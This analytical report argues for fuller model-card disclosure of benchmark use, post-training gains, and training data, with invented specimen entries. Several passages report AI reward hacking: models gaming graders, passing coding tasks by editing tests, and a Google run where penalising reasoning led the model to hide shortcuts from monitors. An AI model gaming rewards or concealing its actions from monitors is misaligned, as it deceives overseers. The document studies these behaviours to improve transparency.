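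The arrangement still matters because OpenAI kept its access. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, and the benchmark now has 338. Epoch AI states on the benchmark's web page that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to some of it. Any developer in this position should disclose its funding and access in its own card, along with the date it received the questions and which staff could open them.

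### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

Some benchmarks become so familiar to developers that their scores are no longer very informative. OpenAI concluded that this had happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing problems it assembled in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives OpenAI's two reasons for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark.

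The first is that many of the problems are faulty. OpenAI took 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Often the tests required something the problem description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name, so working fixes failed.

The other reason is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes.

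Together, these findings make high scores hard to interpret. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% two months later, so it must have solved at least 50 of them. It may have solved some by skilfully guessing what the tests require, since OpenAI described the faulty problems as "extremely difficult or impossible". But GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the software's later release notes.

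Epoch AI runs *SWE-bench Verified* independently and now labels it "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, although it had found some contamination in that benchmark too.

OpenAI's explanation was unusually detailed, and other developers should explain their reasons as fully when they drop a benchmark. They should also report the new model's score on that benchmark before retiring it. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the developer dropped the benchmark because it was flawed or because the new model did poorly on it.

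### Declaring which benchmarks guided the work

Ai2 set a useful precedent with Tülu 3 in 2024 by dividing its benchmarks into a development set and an unseen set, which it held out until the recipe was final. Both sets covered similar skills, so comparing them would show whether the recipe had improved only the scores Ai2 was tracking. For general knowledge, MMLU was in the development set and MMLU-Pro in the unseen set, though this is a weak pairing because MMLU-Pro reuses many of MMLU's questions. Ai2 also held out benchmarks for the base models of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3.

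Other developers can do the same in five steps:

1. Before development starts, list the benchmarks and mark each one as development or held-out.
2. Keep the held-out questions and scores away from everyone who makes decisions about training.
3. Log every benchmark run, with the date, the version of the model and any decision that followed.
4. Choose the version to release and record the date.
5. Run the held-out benchmarks and publish all the results, including the bad ones.

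If a developer changes the model because of a disappointing benchmark result, the card should list that benchmark as a development benchmark. The card should also give the date the developer first ran each benchmark, so that readers can compare it with the date of the final choice. The developer could lie about the dates, but a false date is riskier than a vague assurance because a former employee or the benchmark's owner might be able to disprove it.

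Safety tests need slightly different treatment because ignoring them until the model is finished would be reckless. Developers should use some during development and keep others, with different scenarios, for testing the finished model.

### Whether a famous benchmark can be held out

One objection is that every developer knows the famous benchmarks. Its staff have read the questions, seen competitors' scores and probably used the benchmarks on their previous model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can effectively detect or forbid training on the test task. They compare it to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers didn't ban it afterwards, and other athletes took it up.

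A developer can hold out a benchmark it already knows about by not checking the model's scores on it until its choices are final. This is within the developer's control and is enough to prevent the selection effect. The objection is still a good reason not to call a famous benchmark "unseen".

Staff who remember a benchmark can write practice tasks that resemble it. If a developer tuned its previous model on a benchmark and then reused the recipe, the new model inherits some of that tuning even if nobody looked at the score again. The model card should therefore also say when the benchmark was first run on any earlier model in the same family.

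Developers will have known about most famous benchmarks for years, so it would be more honest to list them as development benchmarks. They are still useful for comparing a model with older ones. Questions written after the training plan was settled, or kept private by someone else, give better evidence that a model's abilities extend beyond the tests its developer had in mind.

### Specimen entry for the example model

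All details are invented. The developer chose the version to release on September 4, 2026.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | A benchmark counts as held-out only if nobody working on the model saw a score on it before September 4, 2026. |
| Development benchmarks | All 24 that the developer searched for in the training data. An attached file gives the dates of the first run on this model and on any earlier one, the number of runs and the decisions that each benchmark influenced. |
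| The 500-problem coding benchmark | Development. First run on the previous model in February 2025 and on this one on May 11, 2026. 64 runs in total. The developer used it to compare pretraining snapshots and to choose among ten candidates for release. |
| Effect of choosing the best candidate | The ten candidates scored from 77.0% to 80.0%, with an average of 78.5%. The developer released the highest scorer. The correlation between their errors was about 0.7. If all ten were equally good, luck added about 1.5 points to the 80.0%. Readers should not subtract this from the clean score. |
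| Public practice questions | The training data includes the practice questions of 6 development benchmarks, named in the attached file. The coding benchmark has none. |
| Practice tasks that resemble a benchmark | About 60,000 reinforcement learning tasks ask the model to repair open-source code, and automatic tests grade the result. The developer designed them after studying the coding benchmark. |
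| Private access | The developer paid for the translation test and has had all its questions and answers since June 2026. Four evaluation staff could open the file. Nobody who made decisions about training could. |
| Held-out benchmarks | The law exam, the translation test and the 200 new coding problems. First run on September 7, 8 and 9, 2026, once each. |
| Changes after the held-out runs | None. |
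| Benchmark left out of the main results | A spreadsheet test, one of the 24. Staff found errors in 38 of its 200 reference answers. The model's last score was 51.0%. |

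## Reporting post-training and its share of the gains

A model's final score alone doesn't show how much it learned in post-training. The example model's base version scored 45% on the coding benchmark, and its final version scored 80%. The model may have gained those 35 points by becoming better at programming, or only by learning to present answers in the expected form. It may also reason for longer before answering, or have learned to retrieve solutions it memorized in pretraining.

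### What the entry should contain

A useful entry covers five things:

- the stages of post-training, in order, with a score after each one;
- the sources and amount of data in each stage;
- the kinds of task in reinforcement learning, and what earned a reward;
- the computation used, as a percentage of pretraining;
- the base model's scores beside the final model's, with the prompts used for each.

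Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes the post-training data as instructions with responses, human preferences and examples of tool use, plus "a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems". Disclosing the mathematics corpus helps readers interpret the model's math scores, but without amounts, they can't tell whether it was a minor addition or the main part of the post-training data.

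DeepSeek gave far more detail about R1-Zero, an experimental model it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training ran for 10,400 steps. In each step the model attempted each of 32 questions 16 times, and a program rewarded correct answers and the required format. DeepSeek avoided using a trained model as the judge for these tasks because it had seen models learn to earn reward from such judges without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking.

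These details allow a rough estimate of the computation. The model generated about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek limited each answer to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that, so the total was at most 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion used in pretraining. Each token takes more computation in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate it as well as train on it, but the run probably took no more than a few percent of pretraining's computation.

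Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. Newer figures are harder to use. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The total includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, but it doesn't show how much computation each stage used. Anthropic also publishes a measure of how it allocates computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A company-wide measure can't replace a percentage for one model, because companies also use a lot of computation for experiments.

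### Scoring the base model fairly

A base model has learned to continue text, not to answer questions. If someone gives it a math problem, it may continue with a second problem, as in an exam. Evaluators therefore usually use few-shot prompting, which means beginning the prompt with a few solved examples so that the natural continuation is a solution.

A prompt that suits the base model can lower the final model's scores, and vice versa. DeepSeek found that including solved examples in the prompt consistently lowered R1's scores, and advised users to describe the problem directly. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that wrapping questions in the official chat format substantially lowered the scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models. These models had never trained on that format, so part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from adapting to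 it.

Using the same prompt for the base and post-trained models can inflate the gain. A better method is to choose the best prompt for each model on practice questions, then report both prompts and the scores they produced. If the developer also reports the base model's score in the chat format, readers can see how much of the gain came from learning the format.

R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with short numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the final score as 71.0%, the figure in circulation early that year. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a fixed conversational prompt. If it measured the 15.6% with the same prompt, a better prompt might have raised the starting score, but this is unlikely to explain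 most of the 62-point gain.

For R1 itself, which had a longer post-training process, DeepSeek published scores after every stage:

| Stage completed | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few thousand example answers | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| More example answers, including non-reasoning tasks | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
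| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The last stage raised the AIME score by less than two points, which is well within the noise for a 30-question test, but raised the preference score by more than 25 points. A single figure for "the effect of reinforcement learning" would not have shown this difference. Every developer saves models between stages, so producing a table like this one requires only running the tests on them.

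### Dividing a gain between two causes

Comparing a model's base and final versions shows what post-training added. Readers often also want to know why a new model beats the previous one. Usually both the base model and the post-training have changed, so the answer depends on how the developer divides the credit between them.

Suppose a developer tests all four combinations:

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
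|---|---|---|
| **Old base model** | 40 | 60 |
| **New base model** | 52 | 80 |

The new model gained 40 points, from 40 to 80. If the developer changes the post-training first, that change adds 20 points (from 40 to 60), or half the gain. If it changes the base model first, the new post-training adds 28 points (from 52 to 80), or 70% of the gain. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the two changes add 8 points more together than they do separately.

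One solution is to average the two orders. With $S_{b,p}$ as the score of base model *b* with post-training *p*, the credit for post-training is

$$\frac{(S_{\text{old,new}}-S_{\text{old,old}})+(S_{\text{new,new}}-S_{\text{new,old}})}{2}=\frac{20+28}{2}=24$$

Post-training is therefore credited with 24 points, or 60% of the gain, and the base model with the other 16. This calculation uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors. By convention, it splits the extra 8 points from combining the two equally. Because the percentage depends on that convention, a developer that publishes one should name the method and, preferably, report all four scores.

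The mixed combinations can also give misleading scores, because a developer tunes its post-training for a particular base model. The old base may lack something the new recipe depends on, such as the ability to handle long documents. The score of 60 could then understate what the new recipe would do for the old base after a little adjustment.

A current dispute shows why outsiders want to know how much of the gains come from post-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years from around April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with developers' shift to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, but the timing alone doesn't establish the cause. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's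 models had begun improving faster only in late 2025. Many people attribute this to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist asked whether it was the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had received a year earlier.

Which explanation is right matters because a one-time boost may run out, while AI help with research could keep growing. Base and final scores for Anthropic's models from that period would show whether the speed-up came during pretraining or after it, though that wouldn't be enough to settle the question.

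### Expressing the gain as computation

A ten-point gain may be harder to achieve on one benchmark than on another. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation would have produced the same improvement. The calculation has four steps.

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with computation *C*, without the enhancement.
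2. Measure it again with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the computation that a model without the enhancement would need to match the second result.
4. Divide:

$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

Suppose a base model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations scores 50%, and post-training raises the score to 62%. If the developer's larger base models reach 62% at 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the compute-equivalent gain is 8.

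Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on published results and ran no experiments. These results often gave only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a model trained to use tools such as a calculator, beat GPT-3 on several tests although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation, so Toolformer's gain was more than 20-fold. The researchers had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative together.

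The compute-equivalent gain from post-training can vary enormously between benchmarks. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human examples and preferences, the estimated gain was a factor of more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tests, while many others showed no gain. A compute-equivalent gain in a model card is therefore close to meaningless unless the card names the benchmark.

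A report should also state the amount of computation at which the developer measured the gain, because the gain can change with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses the same kind of multiplier in an invented example, where a new model design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and fourfold at 10<sup>25</sup>. Developers do much of their testing on small models, so a multiplier measured on those models may be wrong for the model they release.

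There may be no bigger base model to compare the largest models with. In that case, the developer should extrapolate and give a range, or leave the field blank.

### Kaplan's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI

Pretraining loss is a way to measure a base model that needs no question prompts. The developer runs the model on a text of *N* tokens that it kept out of the training data, and calculates

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

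Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. (Perplexity is the same measurement on a different scale, $e^L$.)

OpenAI published this measure in November 2026 for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. As Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, it used a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Two weeks later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, set the losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index of results on many benchmarks. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported these values:

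| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measured loss on its own text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. OpenAI's index score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

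This is good evidence that something after pretraining mattered a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better training and how much from longer reasoning, since o1 and o3 also reason for much longer on each question. As Radar Digital points out in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the index scores also come from different test configurations. Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings and OpenAI's models at public settings.

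Base models have since begun improving quickly again. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, while the index score rose from 169.9 to 179.4. An unreleased internal model from November reached a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A share of gains estimated for o3 therefore shouldn't be applied to a model released today.

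Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that some of the Claude models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had advanced the frontier. Better algorithms can improve pretraining as well as post-training, so this doesn't show that post-training produced the gains. Kaplan still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments to find better algorithms need so much of it.

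### Longer reasoning at test time

Giving a model more computation per question can raise its score without further training. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's AIME score by 8.8 points, from 77.9% to 86.7%, by having it answer each question several times and submitting the most common answer. OpenAI's o3 gained about 12 points on ARC-AGI when it used 172 times as much computation.

Davidson and colleagues listed both the costs and the benefits of such methods. Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions to a math problem improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training computation would have, but made each answer 200 times as expensive. That expense may be justified for a hard proof but not for customer service.

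The two kinds of gain are hard to separate completely because reinforcement learning teaches models to reason at length. R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, its answers became longer and its accuracy jumped.

The best disclosure is a curve of score against effort, with the average number of tokens or the cost per question on the horizontal axis. Readers can then compare two models at the same effort, and see how much extra effort raises each model's score. Suppose an old model scores 50% with 2,000 tokens and 58% with 20,000, while a new one scores 60% and 80%. The headline gain might be 30 points, comparing the old model at 2,000 tokens with the new one at 20,000. Training accounts for 10 of those points if both models use 2,000 tokens and 22 if both use 20,000, so the report should also state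 how it divides the gain between training and effort.

If a developer can't publish a whole curve, it should at least run the final model once with the base model's usual answer length.

### When reinforcement learning brings out memorized answers

In 2025, several research teams reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5's math scores even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same training did little or nothing for Meta's Llama. Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had memorized the tests in pretraining.

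They ran a completion test, giving each model the first 60% of every problem and counting how often it reproduced the rest exactly and how often it still gave the right answer. MATH-500 is a popular public set of 500 problems. The version of LiveMathBench they used came out after Qwen2.5.

| Model and test | Rest of problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
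| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Even with only 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remainder 39.2% of the time. It is hard to explain this without memorization.

Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates random arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these and held back 300. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained version. Random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance.

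They also suggested why random rewards could help on memorized tests. The training algorithm stops rewarding further changes once a token's probability has moved by more than a set amount, in their example 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so random pushes tend to cancel out. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit has any effect. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen tokens that are already very likely, including those in a memorized answer.

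The partial-prompt experiment is the strongest part of this work. The arithmetic experiment is less conclusive about the cause, because long calculations differ from competition problems in ways other than being new, and the researchers gave partial credit for near misses. Still, it shows that reinforcement learning can teach real skill when the rewards are correct. Developers should report the gain from post-training on clean items as well as on the whole benchmark. If the gain is much smaller on the clean items, post-training may have mostly taught the model to recall answers.

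### Rewards and penalties on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it, usually with the help of another model, to catch bad behavior. This works only if the model writes down what it is doing. If training penalizes a model for mentioning a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. For safety, the most important fact to disclose about post-training is probably whether the developer rewarded or penalized the written reasoning.

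Google published unusually direct evidence in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning in one training run. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. The figures come from a passage in Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

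Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the model used terms related to reward hacking, fell by 61% during training. But signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

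The 61% is easy to misread as the fall in shortcuts the model admitted to. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, for example, it would have admitted to 89 and hidden 11. If the 26% rise in signs of hacking means that it took 126 at the end, it would have hidden about 46 and admitted to 80. Hidden shortcuts would have quadrupled, while admitted ones fell by only a tenth. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model's behavior got worse.

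One small run can't show how strong the effect would be in a large model. Still, Google cited the result as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Other developers have good reason to check their own training for the same mistake.

DeepSeek deliberately applied rewards to R1's reasoning. It rewarded the model for reasoning in a single language, since R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, while the one for harmlessness also scored the reasoning. Scoring the reasoning for harmlessness could teach a model to keep harmful thoughts out of its reasoning without giving them up. DeepSeek disclosed both choices, so an evaluator can at least take them into account.

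A model card should state whether any reward, penalty or grader had access to the model's written reasoning, even by accident, and if so, for how much of the training. "We do not train on reasoning" is too vague if a grader could see the reasoning while scoring the answer.

The entry should also cover faulty training tasks. Kaplan said that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments and warned that a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores. Some recently reported alignment incidents involved such faults. A developer that found tasks the model could pass by cheating should report how many it found and whether it removed them before or after the model trained on them.

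### The case for disclosing less

Companies guard their post-training methods closely. When METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

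Companies have a safety reason as well as a commercial one to withhold details of post-training. If AI development is already moving too fast, publishing a recipe for better reinforcement learning could speed it up further. I think that justifies withholding how a company generates its tasks or designs its rewards. It doesn't justify withholding the base model's score, and it is almost no reason to withhold whether any training penalty applied to the model's written reasoning.

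Developers have also shown that they will accept some competitive disadvantage. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that publishing OpenAI's pretraining losses gave competitors a clearer view of its position, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar argument about training computation.

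A better objection to some of the fields is that filling them in takes computing power and time. The four-way comparison requires ablations, experiments in which a developer changes or removes one ingredient and trains again. When post-training used 1% as much computing power as pretraining, two extra runs added little. But if reinforcement learning takes up a large part of a model's training budget, they could delay the release and use computing power that the developer needs elsewhere.

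A cheaper report could leave out the full-scale ablations and still be useful. The developer already has saved models from each stage, so it can publish their scores on a few benchmarks. It can give post-training computation as a range, such as 10% to 30% of pretraining computation, and run the four-way comparison on small models, reporting their size. Cost doesn't justify leaving out the questions about written reasoning and faulty tasks, because answering them requires only good records.

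### Specimen entry for the example model

All details are invented. The scores are for the 500-problem coding benchmark unless the entry names another test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stages | Training on 4.6 million example answers, then reinforcement learning on 400,000 tasks. |
| Data sources | Paid contractors, users who had agreed to training, and the developer's previous model. The provenance entry gives dates and terms. |
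| Tasks and rewards | Automatic tests graded 240,000 coding tasks, including 60,000 repair tasks that resemble the coding benchmark. A program checked the answers to 100,000 math problems. A reward model scored 60,000 general requests. |
| Computation | 18% of pretraining: 1% for example answers and 17% for reinforcement learning, including the computation for generating answers. |
| Prompt for the base model | Three solved problems from other projects, without the chat format. The developer chose this from four prompts, using 50 problems outside the benchmark. In the chat format, the base model scored 31.0%. |
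| Score after each stage | Base model 45.0%. After example answers 54.0%. After reinforcement learning 80.0%. |
| Gain on clean items | 34.0 points, from 42.0% (168 of 400) to 76.0% (304 of 400). |
| Length of reasoning | The final model writes an average of 16,000 tokens per problem. Limited to 2,000, about as many as the base model writes, it scores 62.0%. An attached file gives scores at five lengths. |
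| Share of the gain over the previous model | Measured only on versions with 3 billion parameters. Old base and old post-training 22%, new base only 28%, new post-training only 31%, both new 40%. Post-training earns 9 or 12 of the 18 points, depending on the order, and 10.5 (58%) on average. |
| Compute-equivalent gain | Not estimated. None of the developer's base models comes close to 80%. |
| Rewards on written reasoning | None intended. A configuration error let the reward model see the reasoning during 3% of reinforcement learning steps. The developer found the error after training and did not retrain. |
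| Check for hidden shortcuts | Staff examined 200 shortcuts from before the error and 200 from after it. The model had not mentioned 24 of the earlier ones (12.0%) and 31 of the later ones (15.5%). Chance could explain the difference. |
| Faulty tasks | The model could pass 1,900 coding tasks by editing the tests. The developer removed them 40% of the way through reinforcement learning. |
| Withheld | The method for generating coding tasks and the design of the reward model (trade secrets). |

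## How far developers comply

The four specimen entries for the example model would fill several pages of a model card. OpenAI's training section for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, covered the same subjects in one sentence about data and one paragraph about reinforcement learning.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic write about training

In its sentence about GPT-6 Astra's training data, OpenAI wrote that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. It gave no sources, amounts or dates.

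OpenAI's earlier cards were slightly more informative. *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which covered GPT-5.2 in December 2025, listed the same three kinds of source as the GPT-5.4 card (the public internet, partners, and people such as users and trainers). *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) still had that list, but OpenAI dropped it from the GPT-6 Astra card. The list was vague, but customers could at least learn from it that OpenAI trains on user data. OpenAI may have thought the list unnecessary because it had published a longer EU summary the day before, but the card's training section doesn't mention that summary. OpenAI has kept the same layout since then, including the "Model Data and Training" section in *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026).

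Anthropic wrote a little more about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it launched on June 9. It described their training data as a "proprietary mix" and at least listed public web pages, other datasets and synthetic data separately. But almost any large language model would fit that description, and *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, listed the models' training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic has updated the models twice since June. Mowshowitz headed the part of his November review about training "The Usual Model Training Summary".

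OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which it published to comply with AB 2013, refers readers to its system cards for more about how it develops its systems. The GPT-6 Astra card describes the training data as "diverse datasets", so readers who follow that reference may learn little more.

The dates in OpenAI's two legal summaries are also hard to reconcile. In the California summary, OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used it in 2021. In the EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, it gives the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI did not exist in 2013, so the 2013 date may refer to pages that someone else collected. The 2021 date is also odd because OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, though it may apply only to the systems that the California law covers. OpenAI could have explained these dates with one sentence in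 each document, but it did not.

### Late and missing cards

In spring 2025, the main complaint was that model cards came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report like the one for Llama 3. The card did give the number of training tokens and name public Facebook and Instagram posts as a source, which is more than OpenAI disclosed in its training section for GPT-6 Astra.

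OpenAI and Anthropic have since become more punctual. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card when it gave a small group of partners early access, and the GPT-6 Astra card on launch day. Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview even though it had decided not to make the model generally available. But there are still gaps. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card covered the Thinking version but not GPT-5.4 Pro.

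Some cards also change after publication. OpenAI keeps a dated change log for GPT-6 Astra, where it notes that it corrected the scores on HealthBench, a medical test, on September 22 because of a configuration error. Other developers should keep one too, or people may go on citing a score that the developer has quietly replaced.

### Summaries filed under EU law

The EU's duty to publish a training content summary took effect in August 2025 for new models, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026 and found five, none from a major provider. By August 7, the number had risen to 39, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The approaching enforcement date seems to have prompted more summaries than the duty alone had.

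The lab, which is based at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries with a framework of 242 metrics that Blankvoort and colleagues developed. After reviewing earlier research on the quality of software documentation and data, they chose six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the grade for transparency. Accessibility and comprehension make up the grade for usefulness, which measures whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it. The metrics cover the document as a whole and each part of the template, including 54 for general information, 46 for crawled data and 14 for user data.

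The lab graded 38 of the 39 summaries. Most received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It also judged that another 20 models should have had a summary, though that count depends on what qualifies as a separate model. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of three related models, but not for the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had built Sol by modifying Luna, it might not have needed a second summary. The lab plans to treat such models as separate in future because both are large and advanced enough to pose systemic risks under the AI Act.

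The table lists what the lab found for particular developers.

| Developer | Finding in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Separate summaries for models in the same family, which often show important differences. Hard to find. The collection date applies only to "some data". |
| Google | One summary for a whole family, such as "Gemma/Gemini Pro", despite significant differences between the models. Hard to find. |
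| Microsoft | States that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, without confirming that it did. |
| Mistral | Separate summaries for models in the same family. Hard to find. Does not identify its crawler. |
| OpenAI | A summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers reach it through a general help page on the AI Act. |
| xAI | The summary for Grok does not mention removing child sexual abuse material. |
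| MiniMax | The only Chinese developer for which the lab found a summary. |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Moonshot, Tencent, Xiaomi | No summary found. |

Most providers said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody can look up which pages they had. No provider named the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found no information in Anthropic's summary about which domains the company had crawled.

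The lab concluded that most providers are trying to "box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations". The missing domain names are strong evidence for this, because the template explicitly requires them. Some of the lab's other complaints rest on a stricter reading of the rules. For example, it criticized providers for not mentioning data sources that are the subject of lawsuits, but the template has no field for litigation. Its complaint that summaries are hard to find depends on how close they have to be to a model's other documents. One of the framework's three creators also works at Mozilla, whose foundation helped draft the more demanding template that the AI Office did not adopt. The individual findings are therefore more reliable than the letter grades.

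### What OpenAI disclosed a month later

OpenAI published its summary for GPT-6 Astra on September 2, less than four weeks after the lab's criticisms. The summary is far more informative than the model's card but has many of the same faults.

| Subject | What OpenAI disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The template's highest range for every type: over 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video | Any upper limit |
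| Public datasets | Common Crawl, and general descriptions of others | The Common Crawl version and the names of the others |
| Own crawl | GPTBot, from about March 2013 to May 2026 | The name of any domain |
| Licensed data | "Broad partnerships" that may include access to archives | A yes or no on whether it signed commercial licenses |
| User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to privacy settings | The dates and the amount |
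| Synthetic data | Its own models, including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and some third-party models | The names of the third-party models |
| Data made by people | Examples of office work and other tasks from experienced professionals | The amount |
| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" keyword rules, matching against known files, and classifiers | Which of these it used |

The licensing answer is the most evasive. The question calls for a yes or no, but OpenAI ticked "Other" and wrote that it does not pursue partnerships solely to get publicly available data. This leaves open whether it pays for data that is not public.

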